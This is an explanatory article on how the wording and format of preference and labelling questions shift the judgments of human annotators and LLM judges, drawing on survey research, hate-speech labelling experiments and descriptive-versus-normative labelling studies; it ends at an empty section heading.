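# How the fairness and framing of preference questions affect human judgments and the LLM judgments built on them

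## How preference judgments are collected and used

Preference elicitation means asking people or models which of several options they prefer, or how good an option is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on it to assess qualities that no formula can score, such as the clarity of an explanation, the kindness of a tone or the merit of a poem. They pay people, called annotators, to label, rate or compare texts. Developers use some of these judgments to train models and others to check models, including those that now judge texts in place of people.

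The instrument for collecting preference judgments is everything the annotator sees: the wording, the order of the items, the layout, the definitions and the answer options. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that changing the instrument can change the answers, even when the subject of the question stays the same. Annotation is a kind of survey, so the instrument can also change annotators' judgments, and these effects can pass into the models built on those judgments.

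### From the annotator's screen to a reward model

Developers use many of these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a separate reward model to score responses. Third, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them in place of human annotators, and developers adjust the language model towards the responses that score highly.

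In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees a user's request with two responses, A and B, and says which is better. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, annotators talked with a model and chose between two possible answers on an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end. The scale has no midpoint, so it is a forced choice, meaning that annotators must pick one of the listed answers and cannot choose "tie" or "cannot say". Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, does offer a tie. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, his chapter on collecting such judgments, that developers then reduced the eight points to a binary label for training, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

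Lambert describes the design of these screens as more art than science, because researchers have not closely studied how small changes affect the people using them. Annotators also receive written instructions, often long, which the data buyer and the firm supplying the annotators agree on. Outsiders seldom see these instructions. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but the document later disappeared from public view, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course that he recovered a copy. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot find out exactly what question the annotator was answering for most labels.

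To turn labels into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score, here a for response A and b for response B, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a − b, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

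The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. For each labelled pair, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the annotator's choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, which training reduces. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Over many pairs, the scores move towards values that reproduce the annotators' choices.

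The formula scores a response based on the user's request and the response itself, with no term for the wording of the question put to annotators. Suppose that annotators choose A over B 73% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another. The fitted difference between the two responses' scores is 1 under the first wording and about 0.4 under the second, and the reward model cannot separate the effect of the wording from the quality of the responses.

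Randomising the order of responses only partly protects against position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. If response A deserves a 1-point lead over the other response, and being on the left adds 1 point, A wins 88% of comparisons when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. Its average is 69%, compared with 73% without the bias. Neither response gains an unfair advantage overall, but the data understate the gap between them. Biases tied to a feature of the responses, such as length, are more troublesome because the last step of RLHF optimises hard against the scores and, as Lambert warns in the lecture, amplifies such biases in the model's behaviour.

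### Human labels as the yardstick for LLM judges

Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF do without it and use feedback from models. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of a person. It too works from an instrument, namely the written instructions and the texts in its prompt. To find out whether a judge can replace annotators, researchers give it items that annotators have already labelled and see how closely the two sets of verdicts match. That match is human agreement, and researchers report it in several ways:

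- Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the annotators give the same verdict.
- Cohen's kappa corrects that share for the matches that chance alone would produce, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.
- Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same items, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement can make a large difference. If judge and annotator each choose A half the time, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. But if each chooses A 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

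All of these measures treat the human labels as correct. If a leading question biased the labels, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more closely than a judge without it. Low agreement can come from a poor judge or from annotators who would not give the same labels if asked again.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People who write about preference judgments use "fair" for at least three things, and they do not always go together.

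Balance is how evenly a judge's verdicts are spread across the answer slots. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, call this preference fairness and give a formula for it. Over many pairs in random order, the better response should be in slot A about half the time, so a judge that picks slot A in 80% of cases must be responding to something other than quality. Balance does not guarantee accuracy, because a judge that chose by coin toss would also be balanced.

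Fairness can also mean neutral wording, which does not push the respondent towards one answer. "Which response is better, A or B?" is neutral, whereas "How much better is response A?" assumes that A is better. A neutral question can still produce lopsided verdicts if the judge tends to choose whichever response comes first.

Fairness also depends on whose judgments are collected. Annotators disagree, so someone has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them. Lambert's lecture connects this problem to social choice theory, the study of how to aggregate preferences, and to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual preferences into a collective one while meeting a few basic criteria of fairness. Even with a neutral question, a developer who asks an unrepresentative group can be unfair to the people left out.

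Experiments on annotators and LLM judges mostly test balance and neutral wording. A researcher can vary either one within a single study and measure what changes. Comparing two wordings cannot settle who deserves to be heard, which is partly a moral and political question.

### What survey and decision research found

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that RLHF starts by assuming that the annotator has a preference about the response and that the task captures it. Social scientists had tested both assumptions on voters, students and gamblers decades earlier.

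The best-known experiment on question wording dates from 1940. Interviewers asked a random half of an American sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and asked the other half whether it should "forbid" them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them, even though the two answers seem equivalent. Donald Rugg published these figures in 1941, and Frankovic recounts them in *Forbid Or Allow?*, drawing on her experience as director of surveys at CBS News.

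The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser wanted to know whether such effects would replicate, and archived the data from a decade of trials in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (1984). They repeated the forbid/allow comparison once in 1974 and twice in 1976. Opinion had become more tolerant, but the gap remained. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, nearly 80% of respondents opposed forbidding the speeches, while only about 55% favoured allowing them. Schuman and Presser found a similar effect for cigarette advertising on television, but none when they compared "abortion" with "ending a pregnancy".

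Frankovic offers two explanations. "Forbid" is a harsh word and "allow" can suggest approval, so the questions may not be opposites. Alternatively, people without a strong opinion may decline to endorse either proposal, which makes them count as tolerant under one wording and intolerant under the other. She also cautions that differences this large are the exception. In a 1989 survey about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% of respondents would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it. An apparently harmless change of verb can move answers by twenty points but does not always do so, so a developer has to test a wording to know whether it matters.

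In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed how a choice was described while keeping the facts the same. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

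They attribute this to the reference point from which people judge an outcome. People tend to avoid risk when the outcome is framed as a gain, as with "saved", and to accept risk to escape a loss, as with "die". Judging a chatbot's answer is very different from choosing a response to a hypothetical epidemic, but asking annotators which response has more correct statements may differ in a related way from asking which has fewer mistakes, even when the responses are of equal length and both counts must give the same ranking.

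The form of the answer can affect judgments as much as the wording of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. One pair consisted of a 99% chance of winning $4 (with a 1% chance of losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (with a 67% chance of losing $2). Their expected values are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, worked on something else for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

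Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference at every opportunity, asking more for the riskier bet whenever they had earlier chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, whereas carelessness would have produced errors in both directions. Indifference does not explain the result either, because the students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them. Reversals became less frequent when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices instead of selling prices. Fourteen students who received lengthy individual instructions and played for real money still priced the riskier bet higher in more than half of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

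Their explanation is that a person setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. This is a problem for anyone who treats ratings of single responses as interchangeable with side-by-side choices, because the two tasks may draw attention to different features of the same text.

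Some answers may not reflect any preference. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between a person's answers in different years were low, and nearly as low over two years as over four. Gradual changes of mind are unlikely to explain this pattern, because they should weaken the correlation further over time. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the issue and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Another explanation is that vague questions produce unstable answers even from people with settled views. The answers are unreliable under both explanations, but better questions would help only under the second.

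Schuman and Presser showed that a questionnaire can easily miss people who have no opinion. When they asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, 6.8% volunteered that they did not know. When the question mentioned that respondents might not have enough information to say, 29.0% chose that answer. They also asked about an obscure bill before Congress and estimated that around 30% of the public will give an opinion on a proposed law they know nothing about if the question doesn't offer a "don't know" option.

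People who have a view may not make the effort to work it out. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), Jon Krosnick proposed that when a good answer would take substantial effort, some respondents "satisfice", or settle for an answer that is good enough. They may choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, or rate every item in a list about the same. Krosnick supported the theory with a review of existing evidence, not a new experiment. It fits annotation well, because an annotator with two long responses to read can halve the work by approving the first without reading the second.

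How much of this applies to RLHF depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better than the other. They expect more trouble with judgments of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness, and they report inconsistent answers on these in existing RLHF data. They propose three checks based on the older research. Asking the same person the same question on another day can expose non-attitudes, rewording the question can expose constructed preferences, and reordering the responses can expose satisficing. A dataset with only one answer per annotator to each item, under one wording, can't be used for the first two checks.

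## One set of tweets, several labelling forms

To find out how much a labelling form matters, researchers need to vary the form while keeping the texts and definitions the same, and assign annotators to forms at random. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) did this with tweets that annotators labelled for hate speech and offensive language. The annotators judged one tweet at a time rather than choosing between chatbot responses, so their labels were not preferences in the strict sense. The experiment is still a good first case because its five forms differed so little and because language models have since labelled the same tweets under 12 designs.

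### Five forms for the same two questions

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from a labelled corpus of 25,000 that an earlier team had published in 2017. They deliberately included many tweets, 1,925 in all, on which the three earlier annotators had disagreed. They then set the old labels aside and recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks.

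Each annotator began with a tutorial that defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the writer intends to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. It defined offensive language as language that some people would find highly offensive but that is not hate speech. These definitions seem mutually exclusive, but the tutorial included an example of a tweet that was both, and all five forms let annotators apply both labels.

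Kern and colleagues assigned each annotator at random to one form, which the annotator used for up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet on each form. The forms and the resulting shares of "yes" labels were as follows:

| Form | How it asked | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with both labels and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
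| C | Two screens per tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All the tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All the tweets for offensive language, then all of them again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A team using form D would have reported a quarter more hate speech in the same tweets than a team using form A. Random assignment makes the form the likely cause of the difference, and Kern and colleagues found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups.

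Annotators reported more hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were further apart. The share of hate speech labels was lowest when both questions were on one screen, slightly higher when they were on consecutive screens, and highest when annotators answered them in separate passes through the tweets. The order of the questions had a smaller effect. Annotators used the hate speech label more often when that question came first, both on consecutive screens and in separate passes. The share of offensive language labels was almost five points lower when that question came in the second pass, but on consecutive screens its position made almost no difference.

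Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figures on form A. The hate-speech button came first in the list, so annotators may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on. Or seeing the two labels side by side may have led them to focus on the distinction and treat the labels as mutually exclusive. Defining offensive language as something short of hate speech would encourage that. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues write that they should have added a sixth form with the buttons reversed. They also suspect that form A is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

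The researchers suspected that fatigue affected the results for forms D and E. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation by one of them, summarises a later analysis of the same data, which found that annotators became slightly less likely to apply either label as they worked through the task. Fatigue also cannot explain why form E produced more hate-speech labels than forms A, B and C, even though it left hate speech to the second pass.

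### An earlier experiment with a shortcut

Some of the same researchers had already found larger order effects with a form that let annotators skip a question. For *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 annotators label the same 20 tweets. Some chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen. Others answered up to two questions. Those asked about hate speech first saw the question about offensive language only if they answered "no". Those asked about offensive language first saw the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes".

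Kern and colleagues report that annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language when both labels appeared on one screen. The figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when the form began with hate speech, and 39.3% and 33.8% when it began with offensive language. Each tweet could receive only one of the two labels in this experiment, so the total share labelled as either was 82.0% with hate speech first and 73.1% with offensive language first.

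In both orders, annotators leaned towards the answer that spared them a question. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, and it may account for part of the gap. The later experiment asked everyone both questions, so no answer could spare them one. The effect of order on hate-speech labels fell from 7.3 points to 1.4 when the questions appeared on consecutive screens. The two experiments used different sets of tweets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

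The order of the tweets had a stronger effect than the order of the questions. Eckman and colleagues found that annotators labelled 51% of tweets of middling hatefulness as hate speech if they had first seen less hateful tweets, but only 33% if they had first seen more hateful ones. Beck describes this as initial evidence of a contrast effect, in which people judge an item by its difference from what they have just seen. With only 20 tweets, a few unusual ones could account for much of the 18-point gap. Shuffling the tweets separately for each annotator stops the effect from consistently favouring particular tweets, but each judgment still depends on what came before it.

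### Classifiers trained on each form's labels

Kern and colleagues next tested whether the form also affects models trained on the labels. They kept 750 tweets for testing and used the other 2,250 to train BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. They trained separate classifiers for each form and each label, and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. The classifiers learned from individual judgments rather than majority votes, so a tweet whose three annotators disagreed appeared in the training data with conflicting labels.

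They then tested every classifier on the held-out labels from every form. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the classifier predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

On the combined test labels from all five forms, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 77.2% for classifiers trained on form A to 80.2% for those trained on form C. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% for form C to 70.4% for form B. These differences are modest. Ten repetitions reduce the influence of chance in training, but all ten used the same training and test split of the tweets.

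The classifiers' scores also depended on which form was used to collect the test labels. Offensive-language classifiers scored lower on form D's labels than on form E's. They also scored below average on form A's labels, while the hate-speech classifiers scored highest on form A's.

Training and testing on the same form gave no advantage. A classifier trained on form D's labels predicted form D's held-out labels no better than classifiers trained on other forms' labels. If each form's labels had reflected a distinct idea of hate speech, using the same form for training and testing should have helped. The forms may instead have changed how readily annotators said "yes" and how carefully they answered, and a classifier would have difficulty learning those effects from the text of the tweets.

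The classifiers' predictions give this reading some support. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels from any two forms, but between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions of two classifiers trained on different forms. Much of the disagreement between forms was therefore probably ordinary disagreement between different groups of three people, which training averages out.

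The experiment shows a clearer problem for evaluation than for training. If two teams each test a classifier on labels from their own form, one may score higher because its labels are easier. Kern and colleagues found no form that was best overall. They recommend collecting labels under several forms, especially for test sets, and documenting the form used.

### The same tweets, labelled by language models

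In 2023 Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether LLMs were vulnerable to the same effects. Four of them were on the team that later tested this. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven LLMs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 3.1 in a small (8B) and a larger (70B) version, Meta's Llama 4, and Mistral's Large 3 and Medium 3.5.

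Reiter and colleagues varied three features of the task:

- **Structure.** The model gave both labels in one reply with offensive language first, gave both in one reply with hate speech first, or gave each label in a separate request.
- **Presentation.** Each request contained one tweet or a batch of six.
- **Confidence.** The model gave only labels, or added a score from 0% to 100% for its confidence in each.

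Combining these options gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. The definitions and basic instructions were the same in all of them, so the experiment does not measure the effect of paraphrasing the instructions. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at a setting that lets its output vary between runs. A researcher could defend any of the designs, and some have practical advantages. For example, batching cuts the cost by about 76%.

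Reiter and colleagues used these labels to separate two easily confused properties. A model is reliable under one design if it gives the same labels when it repeats the same task, and stable across designs if it gives the same labels when the researcher changes the task in a reasonable way. They measured reliability with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. For stability, they took each tweet's most common label over the three runs, which removes most of the random variation between runs, and compared these labels between designs with Cohen's kappa.

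The median kappa was 0.91 across repeated runs, 0.76 across designs, and 0.54 against the human annotators' majority label. If both sets of labels marked 30% of tweets as hateful, a kappa of 0.91 would mean that they differ on about 4 tweets in 100, 0.76 on about 10, and 0.54 on about 19.

A model can be much more reliable than it is stable. Llama 4 had the highest average reliability of the seven models (0.97), but its average stability was 0.77 and its average agreement with the human majority was 0.50. GPT-5.4 was slightly less reliable (0.93), but it was more stable (0.84) and agreed more with the human majority (0.59). A researcher who chose between the two by repeating one prompt would have preferred Llama 4.

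Agreement with the human labels also depended on the design. For Mistral Large 3, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across the designs and the two labels. A validation study of this model using a single design could have found it poor or passable, depending on which design it used. The human labels are also an uncertain standard, because the majority labels from different forms often disagreed.

### How the design changed the labels

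On average across the seven models, batching lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Asking for both labels in one reply, with offensive language first, raised that share by 2.7 points compared with separate requests. Asking for a confidence score raised the offensive share by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hateful by 1.0 point, so the request changed the labels that the scores were supposed to assess.

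These averages hide large differences between models. Batching raised the share of hate-speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. The effects ranged from an 11.0-point increase in the small Llama 3.1 to a 4.2-point decrease in the larger version. A correction made for one model could therefore make another model's estimate worse.

The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

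### Adding up the uncertainty

To see how much these choices add to the uncertainty of an estimate, Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of "yes" labels for every model, design and run. That gave 252 shares for each label. They then fitted a statistical model that splits each share into five parts:

share = overall average + model + design + model-and-design combination + run

The model part is how far a model tends to fall above or below the average, and the design part is the same measure for a design. The combination part is how much a design's effect differs between models. The run part is the variation between repeated runs of the same model and design.

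For every part except the overall average, the calculation estimates a standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average. Squaring a standard deviation gives a variance, and variances add up if the sources of variation are independent. Reiter and colleagues could therefore introduce the sources one at a time and see how much the total variance increased.

For offensive language, the calculation starts with the error that comes from having only 3,000 tweets. The standard formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of tweets, gives 0.75 points. Variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.36 points. The variances sum to 0.75² + 0.36² = 0.69, whose square root is 0.83, so variation between runs adds very little. Task design, including the combination part, contributes 5.60 points and raises the total to 5.67. The choice of model contributes 3.25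 points and raises it to 6.53.

Multiplying a standard deviation by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error. Dividing the total variance by the sampling variance gives the design effect, a measure that survey statisticians use to compare a complicated survey with a simple random sample. For offensive language, 6.53² divided by 0.75² is about 76, or 76.7 before rounding. Reiter and colleagues report the margins in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point; in percentage points they are:

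| Sources included | Offensive language: margin | Offensive language: design effect | Hate speech: margin | Hate speech: design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | 1.0 | ±1.7 | 1.0 |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 | 1.2 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | 57.7 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | 76.7 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

A design effect of 76.7 means that 3,000 tweets give an estimate about as precise as a simple random sample of 39 tweets with no other source of error. The design effect depends on the number of tweets, because labelling more of them reduces sampling error but does not change the effects of the design and the model. With 300 tweets, it would be between 8 and 9. The standard deviations in percentage points are therefore a better guide for other studies.

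Even those margins probably overstate the problem for an ordinary collection of tweets. Earlier annotators had disagreed on almost two-thirds of the sample, and labels presumably change most easily on such borderline tweets. The margins also describe a researcher who might have picked any of the seven models and any of the 12 designs, whereas someone committed to one model does not face the variation between models. But Reiter and colleagues left out worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and changes of wording, each of which could add variation.

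### People and language models compared

Reiter and colleagues conclude that LLMs are more sensitive to task design than people are. For LLMs, the standard deviation across task designs was 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech. For people, it was 3.3 and 2.7 points across the five labelling forms. If these figures are taken at face value, LLMs are about twice as sensitive.

The comparison must account for differences in what the two experiments varied. Some LLM designs asked for confidence scores, but no human form did, so Reiter and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the six LLM designs that did not ask for them. The standard deviations fell to 4.6 and 5.1 points, 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.

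The human forms and LLM designs also differ in other ways. No human form showed six tweets at once, and batching had the largest average effect on the LLMs' offensive-language labels. No LLM design had a model go through all the tweets for one label and then again for the other. Even the designs that sound alike are different tasks. An LLM that labels hate speech and offensive language in separate requests has no record of the first when it handles the second, whereas a person on form B remembers the question they just answered.

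This also weakens one of the paper's more striking results. Reiter and colleagues report that asking for both labels together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised those of LLMs by 2.7. The people saw both options on one screen, with hate speech listed first. The LLMs gave one label and then the other, with offensive language first, which is closer to form C than to form A. When the LLMs gave the hate-speech label first, the rise was only 1.1 points. People and LLMs may well react in opposite ways, but this comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from the annotators or from how the questions were presented.

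The human totals also combine the judgments of about 180 people per form. If a form made some of them stricter and others more lenient, the changes would largely cancel out. The LLM figure includes variation from the combination of model and design, so opposite reactions by different models add to it.

We can roughly estimate how a group of LLMs would behave from the average effects that Reiter and colleagues report. If the effects of structure, batching and confidence add up, the 12 designs move the average of the seven models by a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for offensive language, close to the human 3.3, and 1.7 for hate speech, below the human 2.7. The greater sensitivity thus seems to belong to individual LLMs and not to LLMs as a group. Researchers normally use one model at a time, so the higher figure for individual models is still the relevant one for them. Neither experiment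 can show whether one LLM is more sensitive than one person.

The small Llama 3.1 also had a large influence on the result. Its reliability averaged only 0.46, and batching lowered its share of offensive-language labels by 20 points, while no other model's share changed by more than 6. Reiter and colleagues recalculated agreement without it, and the median across designs rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. But their variance figures include all seven models, and one erratic model among so few can widen the spread considerably.

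The models and people differed more in how often they applied the labels than in how much the design affected their labelling. With separate requests, single tweets and no confidence scores, the seven models labelled about 79% of tweets offensive on average, while people labelled at most 59% offensive on any form. For hate speech, the models averaged 32%, which is within the human range. The average effects of the 12 designs are too small to close the 20-point gap on offensive language.

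### What confidence scores can detect

Reiter and colleagues checked whether researchers could discard labels for which the model reported low confidence instead of testing several designs. They used the six designs that asked for confidence.

They first measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of agreement with another source. They sorted the labels into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of its labels that agreed with that source. If labels with 90% confidence agree 80% of the time, the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each band.

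The error was 0.22 for offensive language and 0.16 for hate speech against an individual human annotator, 0.07 and 0.10 against another run of the same design, and 0.05 and 0.06 against another design. Confidence therefore matched the models' agreement with themselves much better than their agreement with people. In the pooled figures, it was slightly closer to agreement across designs, although Reiter and colleagues say it was calibrated most closely to repeated outputs. This is probably because the confidence scores understated how often repeated runs agree, which brought them nearer to the lower rate of agreement across designs.

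Reiter and colleagues calculated how often a tweet whose label changed between designs had lower confidence than a tweet whose label stayed the same. This tests whether low confidence identifies the tweets whose labels change, which good calibration on average does not show. A score of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on both labels, and the other models scored between 0.68 and 0.93. For some models, then, low confidence is a useful sign that a label depends on the design, which is a better result than the paper's overall verdict on confidence suggests.

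A list of doubtful tweets is still no substitute for trying another design, because it does not show how far the overall share would move, or in which direction. The confidence scores also depend on the design. All seven models reported lower confidence when the same tweets came in batches, by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language. A rule such as "discard every label below 90%" would therefore remove different tweets depending on whether the researcher had batched them.

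Reiter and colleagues recommend running at least two defensible designs on the same texts with the same model, and repeating the test for every model under consideration. Two designs can reveal a problem but cannot measure its full range, so a study that depends on an exact share needs more than two. A study that only compares groups can be safer with one fixed design, if that design affects every group equally. The same condition applies when an LLM judge compares two chatbots under one set of instructions, because the comparison is unfair if those instructions happen to favour one chatbot's style.

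## Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

A forum that bans obscene language can ask annotators whether a comment breaks the rule, or it can ask whether the comment contains obscene language and let a program apply the rule. Asking about the language looks more objective, and the forum can reuse the labels for other rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people report fewer violations when they give the verdict themselves, even though both methods should logically find the same ones.

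### Four codes, judged two ways

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four fictional codes, modelled on real ones, and collected 2,000 photographs or online comments for each. Each code lists three features, and a photograph or comment breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Dataset | Features that break the code | Extra violations when annotators judged only features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | Shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
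| Meal (school meals) | High in sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (dogs in an apartment building) | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment (online forum) | Negative about race, religion or a similar characteristic; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the descriptive condition, 20 people looked at each item and said whether each feature was present, without ever seeing the code. A program recorded a violation for each person who answered "yes" to any feature, and the result is a descriptive label. In the normative condition, 20 other people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified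 their answer. Their verdict is a normative label.

Descriptive labels contained more violations in all four datasets. Annotators who gave verdicts also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than those who judged only the features.

Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two sets of 20 labels for each item and found a statistically significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which the descriptive annotators disagreed substantially, the share was 63.3%. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the result for comments does not show that the judgment of any particular comment changed. The evidence for comments is the small shift in their average.

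These gaps would probably differ in size on ordinary data, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. They also released the tasks for each condition in successive batches, which guards less well against differences between the groups than the random assignment Kern and colleagues used for their labelling forms. The difference remained when they controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some participants.

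### One dog under both questions

An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose a photograph shows a shaggy, medium-sized dog. Of the 20 people who judge its features, six call it large, five others say it is not well groomed, and nobody thinks it looks aggressive. On each question, a clear majority answers "no". But 11 of the 20 give at least one "yes", so the program records a violation rate of 55%, and under majority rule the dog breaks the code.

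Another 20 people read the pet code and decide whether this dog breaks it. They may also notice that the dog is fairly big and rather untidy, but they take "large" to mean too large for an apartment building and "not well groomed" to mean unkempt enough to turn away. If all 20 find it a close call and decide in the dog's favor, the violation rate is zero. The dog is still a violator in the descriptive dataset, even though nobody in either group said that it broke the code.

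A classifier trained on the descriptive labels would learn to reject dogs like this one.

### Why verdicts are more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, so people may want more evidence before finding a violation. The researchers offer this as one interpretation. They did not test it, which they could have done by varying the penalty for breaking the code, for example.

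They did test several other explanations:

- **Missing context.** A skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party, and only the normative group knew the setting. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which people judged the features after reading, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed from the normative ones.
- **Negative wording.** Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference on a sample of the items.
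- **Fitting the facts to the verdict.** Earlier studies by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and colleagues found that people revise their view of ambiguous evidence to support a conclusion they are forming. However, the verdicts were much the same whether people gave them before or after marking the features.
- **Subjectivity.** People disagree about how big a "large" dog is, but that alone should produce the same spread of answers in both groups, not fewer "yes" answers in one.

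Some of the gap may arise because descriptive annotators judge three features separately, and a "yes" on any of them counts as a violation. If each feature draws a stray "yes" from 10% of people, independently of the other features, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, will produce a violation. This doesn't easily explain why individual features also received fewer "yes" answers in the normative condition. One possible reason is that those annotators usually marked features just after giving a verdict, so anyone who had ruled "no violation" would have contradicted themselves by marking one. The published comparisons do not show how much of the gap would remain if the descriptive group had answered a single question, such as whether the dog has any of the three features.

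Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, gives a slightly different account in *Study*, MIT's news article about the work. She says people would label features differently if they knew the labels would be used for a judgment. The experiment did not isolate the effect of that knowledge. People in the third condition learned the setting but not the code, and people in the normative condition both knew the code and had to apply it.

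### What the classifiers learned

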